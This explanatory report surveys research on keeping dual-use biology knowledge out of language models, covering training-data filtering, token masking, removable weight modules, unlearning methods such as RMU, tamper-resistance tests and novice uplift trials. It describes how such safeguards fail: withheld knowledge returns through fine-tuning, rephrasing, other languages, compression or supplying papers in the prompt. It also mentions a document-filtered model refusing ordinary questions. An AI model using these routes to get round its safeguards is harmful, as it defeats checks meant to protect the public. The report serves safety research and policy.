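# Legal and ethical limits on withholding public knowledge from AI models

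## What public knowledge is, and where it can be kept from a model

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn most of their abilities from text that their developers collect, much of it from the internet. That text includes a great deal of published science, a small part of which could help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Some developers therefore leave such material out of the training data, or try to remove the knowledge from the model afterwards. Most leading laboratories do at least some basic filtering for safety, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). Since anyone may lawfully read the material, the practice raises the questions of when a company may withhold it from a widely used model and whether a government may require the company to do so.

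In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, filtered the text used to train a set of language models. The filter was meant to catch biology relevant to weapons. It removed the abstract of a paper on hepatitis B, even though the abstract is public in Semantic Scholar, a free index of scientific papers. The study compared levels of microRNA, short strands of genetic material that help regulate genes, in white blood cells from patients and healthy donors. It found 45 kinds that were more common in the patients and 62 that were less common. The hepatitis researchers hoped this would help explain how the virus damages the liver.

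Nothing in the abstract explains how to make a virus more dangerous, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filter probably removed a lot of harmless text. Anyone can still look up the paper, but the filtered model may answer questions about it less well than the unfiltered version the group also released, whether the person asking is a liver specialist or someone who intends harm.

Two principles conflict here. The first is that knowledge should be open, because people can check, correct and use only what they can read. The second is that those who can prevent grave harm, especially to very large numbers of people, should take reasonable steps to do so. Few people reject either principle outright. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) describes a common presumption in favour of knowledge and lists exceptions that most people readily accept, including national security, patient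 anonymity and the impartiality of juries.

Virology is hard to sort because so much of it is dual-use, meaning it can be used for good or harm. Research on how a virus enters a cell may help an attacker as well as a vaccine designer. Bostrom calls this danger an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguishes data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where the general idea is enough to guide a capable person.

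Bostrom's list also includes the attention hazard, which bears directly on published science. An attacker has a huge number of possible methods to search through, and anyone who points to the most potent one shortens that search, even if every fact involved is already in print. Bostrom therefore thinks it is a mistake to assume that repeating a public idea can do no further harm. He also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire because they signal that it is valuable.

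### Three meanings of "public domain"

People often describe information of this sort as being "in the public domain". The phrase has three meanings, and they come apart in practice.

In copyright law, a work is in the public domain when nobody holds copyright in it. Most recent journal articles are under copyright. Copyright protects an article's wording but not its facts, so a reader who learns from a copyrighted paper that a certain microRNA rises in hepatitis patients may repeat the finding to anyone.

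Export-control law, which restricts sending sensitive technology abroad, also defines public information. According to Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview*, the US rules on arms exports use "public domain" for information that is published and generally accessible, for instance at newsstands and bookstores. The parallel rules for dual-use goods use "published". Under the current definition, in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology generally falls outside the controls once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it further. The public can get it through libraries, open conferences, websites or subscriptions open to any buyer.

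The legal category does not quite match what people can read. A manuscript that a scientist has submitted to a journal for publication counts as published, although only the editors and reviewers have seen it. But a computer file that a machine tool can use directly to make a gun frame is still controlled even after someone posts it online for anyone to download.

In the third, everyday meaning, public knowledge is information that anyone can get. This is the sense that matters for AI models, so this report uses "public knowledge" to mean information that anyone can lawfully obtain, whether or not the text is under copyright. An article behind a paywall qualifies if any member of the public can buy access, but a stolen laboratory notebook does not, however widely it circulates.

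### How a model comes to contain a paper's findings

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights, each of which sets the strength of one connection in a network. During training, an algorithm shows the network examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. Anything the model retains from the hepatitis paper is stored as slight changes across many weights, so nobody can find the paper in the model and delete it as they would a file.

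The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how models are trained in stages. Developers first collect and clean the text, called the training corpus. In pretraining, they train the network on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting model has broad knowledge but still needs refining. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as medical images for a hospital's model or sample conversations that show when to help and when to decline. Fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining, so people outside the original developer can also do it if they have the model's weights.

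Who holds a model's weights depends on how the developer releases the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it. This allows independent research and private use, but the developer cannot recall the copies. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and customers send in their questions over the internet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models between 3 and 12 months behind the best models, depending on the ability.

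The model is also only one part of the product that people use. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. If a user asks about microRNA in hepatitis B, a search tool can fetch the abstract and add it to the prompt, the text the model responds to. The answer may then be based on information that was never in the training corpus.

### Four points where the paper can drop out

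The first opportunity to withhold the hepatitis paper came before it was public. A state can classify research, a funder can demand a say over publication, an editor can reject a manuscript or ask for cuts, and scientists can keep a result to themselves. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) describes a researcher whose grant from the US Department of Energy requires the department's clearance before publication. Publishing without clearance would not breach the export rules, but the researcher could face administrative, civil or criminal sanctions under other laws. Withholding at the source is the least selective method, since everybody outside the project loses the finding, including the doctors who might have used it and the rivals who might have caught its errors. It also has to happen early, because once libraries and private computers hold copies, a state can make a paper harder to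 find but can hardly make it secret again.

Once a paper is published, the decision to keep it from a model rests largely with the developer, who can leave it out of the training corpus. A publisher also has some influence, because it can keep an article open to human readers while barring the programs that gather text for training. The loss falls on people who use the model or products that others build from it, while human readers lose nothing directly. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in which researchers removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before pretraining. The researchers call it an open question how precisely such a filter can target harmful information, given that general scientific knowledge serves people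 with both harmless and harmful aims.

Users seldom learn what developers have removed from a model's training data. O'Brien and colleagues observed in 2025 that several large developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how. Readers know that the hepatitis abstract was filtered out only because the group published a few samples of what it had removed, withholding the rest as a precaution. If developers pooled their filters, as Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues recommend for weapons-related content, one mistaken entry could keep the same paper out of many companies' models.

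A developer who has already trained on the paper can try to remove its influence by altering the weights, which is called unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers use the word too loosely, and they would reserve it for a strict standard. Under that standard, unlearning is exact if the altered model is statistically indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the same data without the part to be forgotten. Approximate unlearning allows a small gap between the two models, as long as someone states how to measure the gap and how large it may be.

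The hepatitis abstract could serve as *F* because it has clear boundaries. A developer worried about weapons, however, wants to remove a whole subject, and it is often unclear where a subject ends. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop placing the Eiffel Tower in the capital of France. Deciding how much to remove is a policy choice. As with filtering, users of the altered model lose access to what was removed. If the original was open-weight, people who downloaded it earlier still have the old weights.

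The last point at which a developer can withhold knowledge is when the model answers. The developer can fine-tune the model to decline certain requests, or leave the weights alone and put separate filters on what users type and what the model returns. At this stage, the developer can block an anonymous account but serve a hospital. This requires control of the machines running the model, so *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* treats input and output filters as an extra option for developers who don't release their weights. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can leave the filters out.

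At the last three points, a state can also require the developer to take the step. Ordered omission, which a state compels, raises different legal questions from voluntary omission, which a developer chooses, even if both remove the same sentence from the same model.

### Refusing to answer and not knowing

To a user, a model that declines to discuss the hepatitis paper and a model that never trained on it can look much alike, since neither supplies the finding. But engineers say that a model "knows" a fact when it can produce the fact from its weights alone, without the prompt supplying it. A model that refuses may still know the fact in this sense, with the developer having only trained or restricted it so that it does not normally state the fact. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) similarly distinguishes removal, which aims to eliminate the influence of chosen data on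 a model's weights, from suppression, which works on its outputs.

Yoon and colleagues collect cases in which supposedly forgotten material came back after a user rephrased the question or asked it in another language. A little more fine-tuning could also bring it back, and compressing the weights, a routine step to save memory, could do so by accident. None of these should work on a model that lacks the knowledge. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language post about the group's experiment, gives the example of a model that doesn't know how to build a bomb, which would be of little help to a bomber even if it never refused a request.

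For the honest user, a refusal is in one respect better than ignorance, because it is visible. The liver specialist who meets a refusal knows that something is being held back and can go to the library or complain to the company. If the model instead lacks the knowledge, it may give a vague answer or a confident error, and she can't tell whether the gap is deliberate or an ordinary weakness.

A model with nothing about hepatitis B in its weights can still read about it in a prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant abstract into the prompt, their filtered models answered questions about it nearly as well as the unfiltered one did. This weakens filtering as a defence for open-weight models, because anyone can supply the text. EleutherAI sees a possible use for it in closed models. A developer could keep dual-use papers out of the weights and store them in a separate database, which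 the search tool would open only for users the developer trusts. The liver specialist could then use the model to consult her paper once the company had checked who she was.

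## How text is left out of training, and how knowledge is removed afterwards

Training corpora are too large for people to read in full, so developers need a program to decide which documents to drop. O'Brien and colleagues started from about 410 million web documents. For examples of what to filter, they used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of test questions and research papers that Li and colleagues released in 2024. Specialists wrote its nearly 1,300 multiple-choice biology questions to cover proxy knowledge, which is harmless but closely related to a hazard. A model that fails them probably lacks the hazardous knowledge too, and researchers can discuss the results openly because the questions are safe to publish. Li and colleagues also supplied 24,453 papers on the proxy subjects and 66,360 on general biology.

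### From a word list to a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues first made a list of suspicious terms. They had Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 go through about 15,000 of the proxy papers and pick out scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its uses in their sample of biology papers were in proxy papers. The final list has 6,178 terms. Many name viruses, but the list also includes "bioinformatics", "memory B cells" and "immunosuppressive therapies".

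A text search checks every document against the list of terms. A document with fewer than two of the terms stays in the corpus, and more than 90% of documents pass at this point. The search takes little compute. On a labelled test set, it flagged 98% of the documents about proxy subjects, but only 44% of all the documents it flagged were about those subjects.

The flagged documents can then go to a classifier, a small language model that sorts text into categories. The group trained theirs on nearly 200,000 documents. Because the knowledge may appear outside research papers, they had another model rewrite many of the papers as lectures, exams and news articles. The classifier reads a document in chunks and estimates how likely each chunk is to contain proxy knowledge. If any chunk scores above a chosen threshold, the program removes the document.

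The filter that removed the hepatitis B abstract had a threshold of about 1%, because the researchers would rather lose harmless text than let proxy knowledge through. At a threshold of 50%, the classifier would have removed 2% of the documents in the last stage of training instead of 5%. So it had rated about three-fifths of the documents it removed there as probably harmless.

To keep the amount of science in the corpus roughly constant, the group replaced the removed documents with ones that the word list had flagged but the classifier had cleared. The whole procedure increased the computation used in training by less than 1%.

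### What the filtered models lost

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models that were identical except for their data. Each has 6.9 billion parameters, or weights, and learned from 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The main stage of training used 500 billion tokens of general web text, and the final stage used 50 billion from a mixture with more science and more worked questions. In the main stage, the weak and strong filters both dropped all of the roughly 35 million documents that the word list flagged. In the final stage, the strong filter did the same, while the weak filter used the classifier.

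| Model | Documents removed, main stage | Documents removed, final stage | Biology proxy, multiple choice | Biology proxy, completion | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 8.4% | 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 8.4% | 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

Random guessing would score 25% on either biology test. The researchers adapted the WMDP questions because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the originals. For the multiple-choice column, they removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In the completion test, the model doesn't see the options, and the researchers check which of the four answers it rates as most probable.

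Both filtered models fell to about the level of guessing on the completion test, but on multiple choice they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. The strongly filtered model scored slightly higher on multiple choice than the weakly filtered one, even though more text had been removed from its training data, so a difference of a point or two between models probably means little.

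The average score on four standard tests of general knowledge hardly changed. The apparent gain under the weak filter comes almost entirely from one test, which involves predicting the last word of a passage, where the score rose by seven points. Swings that large could also hide a small loss.

The filters removed many harmless texts besides the hepatitis paper. Random samples of the removed text include a review of possible infectious causes of Crohn's disease, an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics, a news item about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, a page about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about disguising compiled code. O'Brien and colleagues still suspect that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much, because removing about a tenth of the training documents only slightly lowered the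 models' scores on general tests.

That conclusion depends on what the tests cover. To measure knowledge of harmless biology, the group used school and college questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test with 57 subjects. They left out the virology and medical genetics questions because those overlap with WMDP. A biology filter is most likely to remove something useful in these subjects, which would include the liver specialist's questions.

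### Further training and facts in the prompt

Since anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, O'Brien and colleagues also measured tamper resistance, which is how much further training it takes to restore knowledge that a developer kept out or removed. They trained the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of WMDP's proxy papers. All the scores rose, but the filtered models still did noticeably worse than the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, typically failed within a few hundred steps of such training.

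Harmless training can also break a safeguard by accident. Circuit breaking fine-tunes a finished model so that its internal processing goes wrong when an unwanted subject comes up. When the group trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia articles, a model with circuit breaking quickly recovered its knowledge, while the filtered models learned no proxy biology.

O'Brien and colleagues don't regard 300 million tokens as a large amount. Anyone equipped to do a little fine-tuning could do much more at small extra cost. They think finding good text would be harder, and note that WMDP's questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to put together. For public knowledge, most of that cost is in selecting the papers, since they are already available to read. In a separate test, training on the selected WMDP papers restored more of the knowledge than training on the same amount of text that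 the filter had removed. The researchers speak of tamper resistance rather than robustness because they expect enough good data to undo the filter's effect eventually.

Putting the missing facts in the prompt is a much easier way to get around the filter. The group tested this with 1,000 abstracts of proxy papers. Claude wrote a question about each, which had to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for one who had the abstract. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but nearly matched the unfiltered model with them. Because a search tool can supply such text, filtering protects least where the information is easy to look up.

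Circuit breaking, by contrast, stopped the models from using the abstract, but further training undid it. Models with both safeguards did better than models with either one alone, though no combination worked when the researchers trained the models further and also gave them the abstract.

The group also tried teaching the filtered models false biology, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than gaps in knowledge. They had Claude rewrite the proxy papers with errors and added the rewritten papers to the training data. The false papers did not clearly help and sometimes raised the models' scores on the proxy questions. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

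Filtering seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. Other researchers have filtered out toxic text and found the resulting models sometimes easier to provoke. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs no specific knowledge to be rude, whereas a precise scientific fact comes from a few documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

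### Anthropic's figure of 33%

The headline result of the Anthropic experiment by Chen and colleagues is that filtering reduced performance on harmful questions "by 33% relative". The questions came from WMDP, and the model's accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The researchers compare only the parts of these scores that lie above the 25% expected from guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.33

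The arithmetic is correct, and subtracting the guesses is reasonable, since random guessing still gets a quarter of the answers right. But the same result is also a fall of 2.9 percentage points, or about 9% fewer correct answers.

The 2.9-point fall is probably real. Chen and colleagues give each accuracy with a margin of 0.4 points. If that is a standard error, the uncertainty of the difference is only about 0.6 points. The relative figure is less precise, and anything from roughly 20% to 45% would fit the data.

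The result is harder to extend to a more capable model, because this one knew so little. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, an accuracy of 33.7% means that it knew about 12 answers in every 100, and the filtered model knew about 8. The filter might take away a third of what a strong model knows, or only the same few answers. The experiment can't show which.

By the same formula, O'Brien's weak filter removed about 50% of the above-chance score on multiple choice and 84% on completion. This shows how much a "relative" figure can depend on the form of the test. The two experiments used different models, questions and filters, so their results don't show that one filter is better.

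Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can do well in testing and badly in use. They compared six kinds of classifier on documents that a model had written for the purpose, and the best was a large model with written instructions about what counts as harmful. When they used this model to double-check what a smaller classifier had flagged, the language model they trained on the filtered text did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained without any filter. They think real web documents were too unlike the artificial ones. With the smaller classifier alone, they found no significant loss on harmless tests at their chosen threshold. When they filtered more aggressively, scores fell most in chemistry and biology.

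### Removing words instead of documents

Both groups dropped whole documents, which discards useful text when only a sentence or two is unwanted. A page about hydroponic farming, for instance, may mention in passing that the method reduces foodborne illness. Filtering can also remove too little, because a model can learn from short passages left in the data. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from short quotations in English pages.

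*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi of Anthropic and Stanford University and the independent researcher Alec Radford, tests two ways of filtering single tokens. With masking, the unwanted tokens stay in the text as context, but the model isn't trained to predict them. With removal, a placeholder replaces the tokens, so the model never processes them.

Their largest model has 1.8 billion parameters, too few to learn much that is dangerous. So they used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject, since small models can learn some of it. They aimed to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject.

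Rathi and Radford express the effect as a slowdown, meaning how many times more training computation the filtered model used than an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, removing tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7000-fold, and removing documents about 30-fold. The larger figure doesn't mean that teaching the model medicine afterwards would take 7000 times more effort. It is also presumably an extrapolation, because the models in the study differ in training computation by a factor of only about 100.

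Other tests supported this finding. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. When the researchers asked common health questions, the token-filtered model's answers were at most a tenth as likely to be correct as the unfiltered model's. Some were fluent nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Performance in biology fell slightly, with no visible loss in other subjects.

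Filtering might also make it harder to teach a model to decline questions about the missing subject, because the model might not recognise them. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and it still answered the ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

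The researchers think this is because the token-filtered model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That would also explain why their filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another. A developer could thus teach a model that lacks virology to say it can't help with the subject, so the liver specialist would at least know about the gap. But the model could hardly learn to refuse only the dangerous part of virology.

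Token filtering depends heavily on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled a small share of the tokens, the filter lost much of its effect. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but this also weakens the model's other abilities.

### Storing knowledge in removable parts

Another approach accepts that some labels will be wrong. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) train a model on all the text but control which weights learn from it. They reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Text with that subject's label changes only the reserved weights. When the model trains on text that is clearly about something else, they switch the reserved part off so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. Text with an uncertain label can change any of the weights. After training, they set the reserved weights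 to zero, which deletes what those weights had learned.

This method works even when some labels are missing, because once the reserved weights begin to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes those weights. Shilov and colleagues tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on one million tokens of it. A filter that missed the same text would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data.

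They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. When they compared models with equal knowledge of other subjects, theirs knew less about biology than those trained on filtered data. Their method needed about 5% more computing.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their network has separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, which stands in for a company's private code. Whoever runs the model can switch each module on or off. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off had nearly the same effect as filtering the subject out of the training data, and one training run replaced five.

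A developer that filters its training data has to decide before training what the model will lack for every user. If it put the knowledge in a module instead and kept the model closed, it could decide user by user, as it already can with refusals. It would still have to delete the module before releasing the weights, because anyone with the weights could switch it on.

### Unlearning, and why the knowledge comes back

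Developers must plan for filtering and localization before training. Unlearning starts from a finished model, so it takes much less computation than training a new one. The developer needs a "forget set" of text on the unwanted subject and a "retain set" of text on subjects the model should keep. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses normal training by changing the weights so that the model gets worse at predicting the next token in the forget set.

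Li and colleagues published a subtler method together with WMDP, called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), and later studies often use it for comparison. It acts on the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model reads. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the following sum as small as possible:

‖h(F) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(R) − h₀(R)‖²

Here h(F) is the altered model's activation for text in the forget set. The method pushes it towards c·u, a vector of chosen length c in a random direction u, so that later layers receive noise. For text in the retain set, h(R) is the altered model's activation and h₀(R) is the original model's, so this part of the sum penalises any change to other knowledge. The number α sets the weight of that penalty.

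A model can satisfy this formula while the knowledge stays in its weights, because disrupting the activations at one point in the network is enough. A small change to the weights can do that, and further training can then reverse the change without teaching the subject again. Rathi and Radford's results fit this account. When they trained an RMU model on medical text, its errors dropped steeply almost at once, while those of the filtered models declined gradually.

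Many later tests have found the same weakness. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters originally answered 64.8% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. Gradient ascent lowered its score to 38.9%, but brief further training raised it back to 61.0%. The paper's proposed method resisted further training better, but the model's score still rose back to 58.4% after longer training.

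A low score just after unlearning can therefore be misleading. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), the methods with the best initial scores tended to lose the most of their effect afterwards. RMU reduced one model's accuracy on the removed subject almost to chance, but further training restored 28 percentage points. Gradient ascent left the same model close to chance on general questions too. Further training then raised its general accuracy from 26% to 55%, which suggests that gradient ascent had damaged the model generally rather than removed a subject from it.

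The knowledge can return even when nobody trains the model on the forgotten material. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), training on harmless text with the same sentence structure as the forgotten material can be enough. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), models that had unlearned both biology and cybersecurity regained one when retrained on the other. This suggests that a single shallow change was blocking both subjects, since the result would be hard to explain if each had been erased separately.

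Some newer unlearning methods hold up better after further training. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) scores how well unlearning lasts, with higher scores being better. Under a standard method, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.37 after further training. With the paper's addition, it was still 0.64.

Others would rather keep the knowledge in the model. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that hazardous and harmless science share most of their vocabulary and concepts, so removing one damages the other. It proposes putting a special marker before hazardous sentences in the training text, so that the model learns both the content and what to refuse. This would spare the liver specialist's paper. However, Chen and colleagues object to marking methods in general because the model still acquires the harmful knowledge, and a determined user may get it out. This is a serious objection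 for open-weight models.

### How much retraining each method withstands

Most researchers agree that leaving knowledge out of training holds up better than removing it later, but they disagree widely about how much better. The table shows how much further training on the withheld subject each model needed to match an unfiltered one.

| Model and test | Document filtering | Unlearning (RMU) | Other method |
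|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion parameters, biology questions | not level after 300 million tokens | not tested | circuit breaking: level after a small amount |
| 254 million parameters, predicting biology articles | 85 to 92 million tokens | 13 million | removable weights: 92 million |
| 1 billion parameters, predicting medical papers | 0.10 million tokens | 0.15 million | suppression during training: 2.09 million |

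The top row comes from O'Brien's experiment and the middle row from the Wikipedia test by Shilov and colleagues. The bottom row, from *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), is far less encouraging. At the average length of the WMDP papers, 0.10 million tokens is about 16 papers. When Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to an already filtered model, the combination still failed after about 24 papers' worth of text. Rathi and Radford also found that document filtering was only about 1.5 times as durable as RMU in their largest models, although token removal was 13 times as durable.

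Part of the difference probably comes from what the unfiltered models had trained on. In the Wikipedia test, the unfiltered model had already trained on more than 100 million tokens of the same kind of biology article, so the filtered model had a lot to learn before it could match it. In the medical test, the unfiltered model had learned its medicine mainly from educational web pages. A filtered model that trains on research papers soon picks up their style, which alone improves its predictions, so it may match the unfiltered model before it has learned much medicine. Picking up a style helps less with O'Brien's exam questions, which require particular facts.

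A claim that a model resists tampering therefore means little unless readers know how the model was tested. A regulator would think document filtering a strong barrier or almost useless, depending on whether they relied on the top row or the bottom row.

Glarou and Jaggi also strengthened filtering by applying one step of gradient ascent, every 50 steps of pretraining, to some of the medical documents they had filtered out. The advantage over filtering alone grew with each larger model they tried, reaching about 20 times the resistance at one billion parameters. Knowledge of biology suffered slightly more than under filtering alone. Even so, text equivalent to a few hundred papers is enough to undo the safeguard.

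### Proxies, small models and multiple choice

All of these studies use substitutes for the dangerous knowledge that motivates them. They remove medicine, Spanish, Wikipedia's biology articles or harmless topics related to weapons research, on the assumption that truly hazardous knowledge would behave the same way. It might be easier to remove, since fewer documents contain it, or harder, if a capable model can infer it from what remains. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unanswered question, since language models have shown a surprising ability to infer general knowledge from separate pieces in their training data. Another question it lists is whether filtering one domain can have large unintended effects on another.

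The models are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the effect of size is uncertain. Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew, as did Roland and colleagues. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a large enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past a filter. The results also may not carry over to other kinds of model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes this as an open question for models that learn from biological sequences instead of text.

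Multiple-choice questions are quick to mark and easy to compare, but they test only whether a model recognises a fact. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that helping someone in a laboratory may also require a model to interpret images, use software and plan a long series of steps. They used text-only models with no training as chat assistants, and trained the classifier only on English. A lower score on a multiple-choice test is evidence that the model knows less, but not that fewer people could do harm, because that also depends on what they can find elsewhere.

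A more convincing experiment would compare two leading models that differ only in their training data and test them on realistic tasks. The computing contract for O'Brien's pretraining runs cost $476,000. To repeat the comparison at full scale, a company would have to train its largest model twice.

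## Whether leaving out facts that anyone can look up reduces harm

Even if a filter kept a model from learning anything from the papers its developer wanted to exclude, anyone could still read those papers in a library or online. Critics can therefore object that leaving out public facts gives honest users a worse model without preventing harm, because a person who intends harm will look the facts up.

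Safety depends on uplift, the added ability to do harm that a person gains from a model compared with the other sources open to them. The objection that anyone can look up the facts would succeed if a model only repeated them. A model trained entirely on public text could give a lot of uplift if that text is hard to find or understand, but none if the user's real difficulty is handling cells in a laboratory.

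### What a model adds to a library

A reader has to find the few articles that matter among the many millions in the biomedical literature. A model can help someone who has only a vague description and doesn't know what terms to type into a search engine. It can also tell the user which of a dozen published methods is most likely to work, which is the attention hazard that Bostrom warns of. It can combine findings from papers that never cite each other and explain them in plain words. It can also point out a mistake in the user's plan, which a book can't do.

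Omission does little against someone who already has the right text, because a filtered model can still explain a paper that the user puts in the prompt. It does more against someone who doesn't know which text to look for, or who has misunderstood a step without realising it. That person is usually a novice, so the case for omission depends partly on how much models help novices in practice.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

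*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block hazardous questions.

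Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The virus was harmless and is used in gene therapy, but the tasks resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave safety training and a short course on using language models, but did not teach biology. Participants received only the goal of each task and had to choose their own methods and materials. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

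The main outcome was success in all three central tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). Four people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the chance of success to a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

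Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Participants with models also finished that task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the group with models completed 21 of them. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

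The transcripts partly explain why the models did not help more. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA task they often supplied wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. Participants with models ordered their first materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because much of the work is easier to copy from a video than from text.

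The trial puts a rough limit on how much omission could have hindered these users, although it didn't compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one. If an entire model helps users only a little more than the internet does, removing part of its knowledge can take away only some of that small benefit. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case, because users and models will both improve. On the other hand, the trial made the task easier by supplying a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

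### What newer studies change

Novices gain much more from models when the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people difficult biology questions and computing tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that had an expert score, participants with models beat experts without them. The models often did better alone than novices did with them, so some participants must have failed to get or recognise good answers.

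These were also 2025 models, so the contrast with the laboratory trial comes mainly from the kind of task. Earlier studies of planning had found less effect. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), an OpenAI study of 100 people found at most a mild and statistically insignificant gain from GPT-4, and the research institute RAND found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans.

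A reanalysis of the laboratory trial, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), bears more directly on omission. The study, done for RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. A lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only thing holding the novices back. In one example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method for joining them, while a 2026 model got both right.

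This weakens the objection that the facts are already public. The correct method was available online to everyone in the trial, but most failed to find or apply it, and a model that described it correctly might have helped. The aim of a filter would be to keep a model about as unreliable on such questions as the 2025 models were. However, novices might have failed even with better advice, and the newer model's accuracy may come as much from better reasoning as from more factual knowledge.

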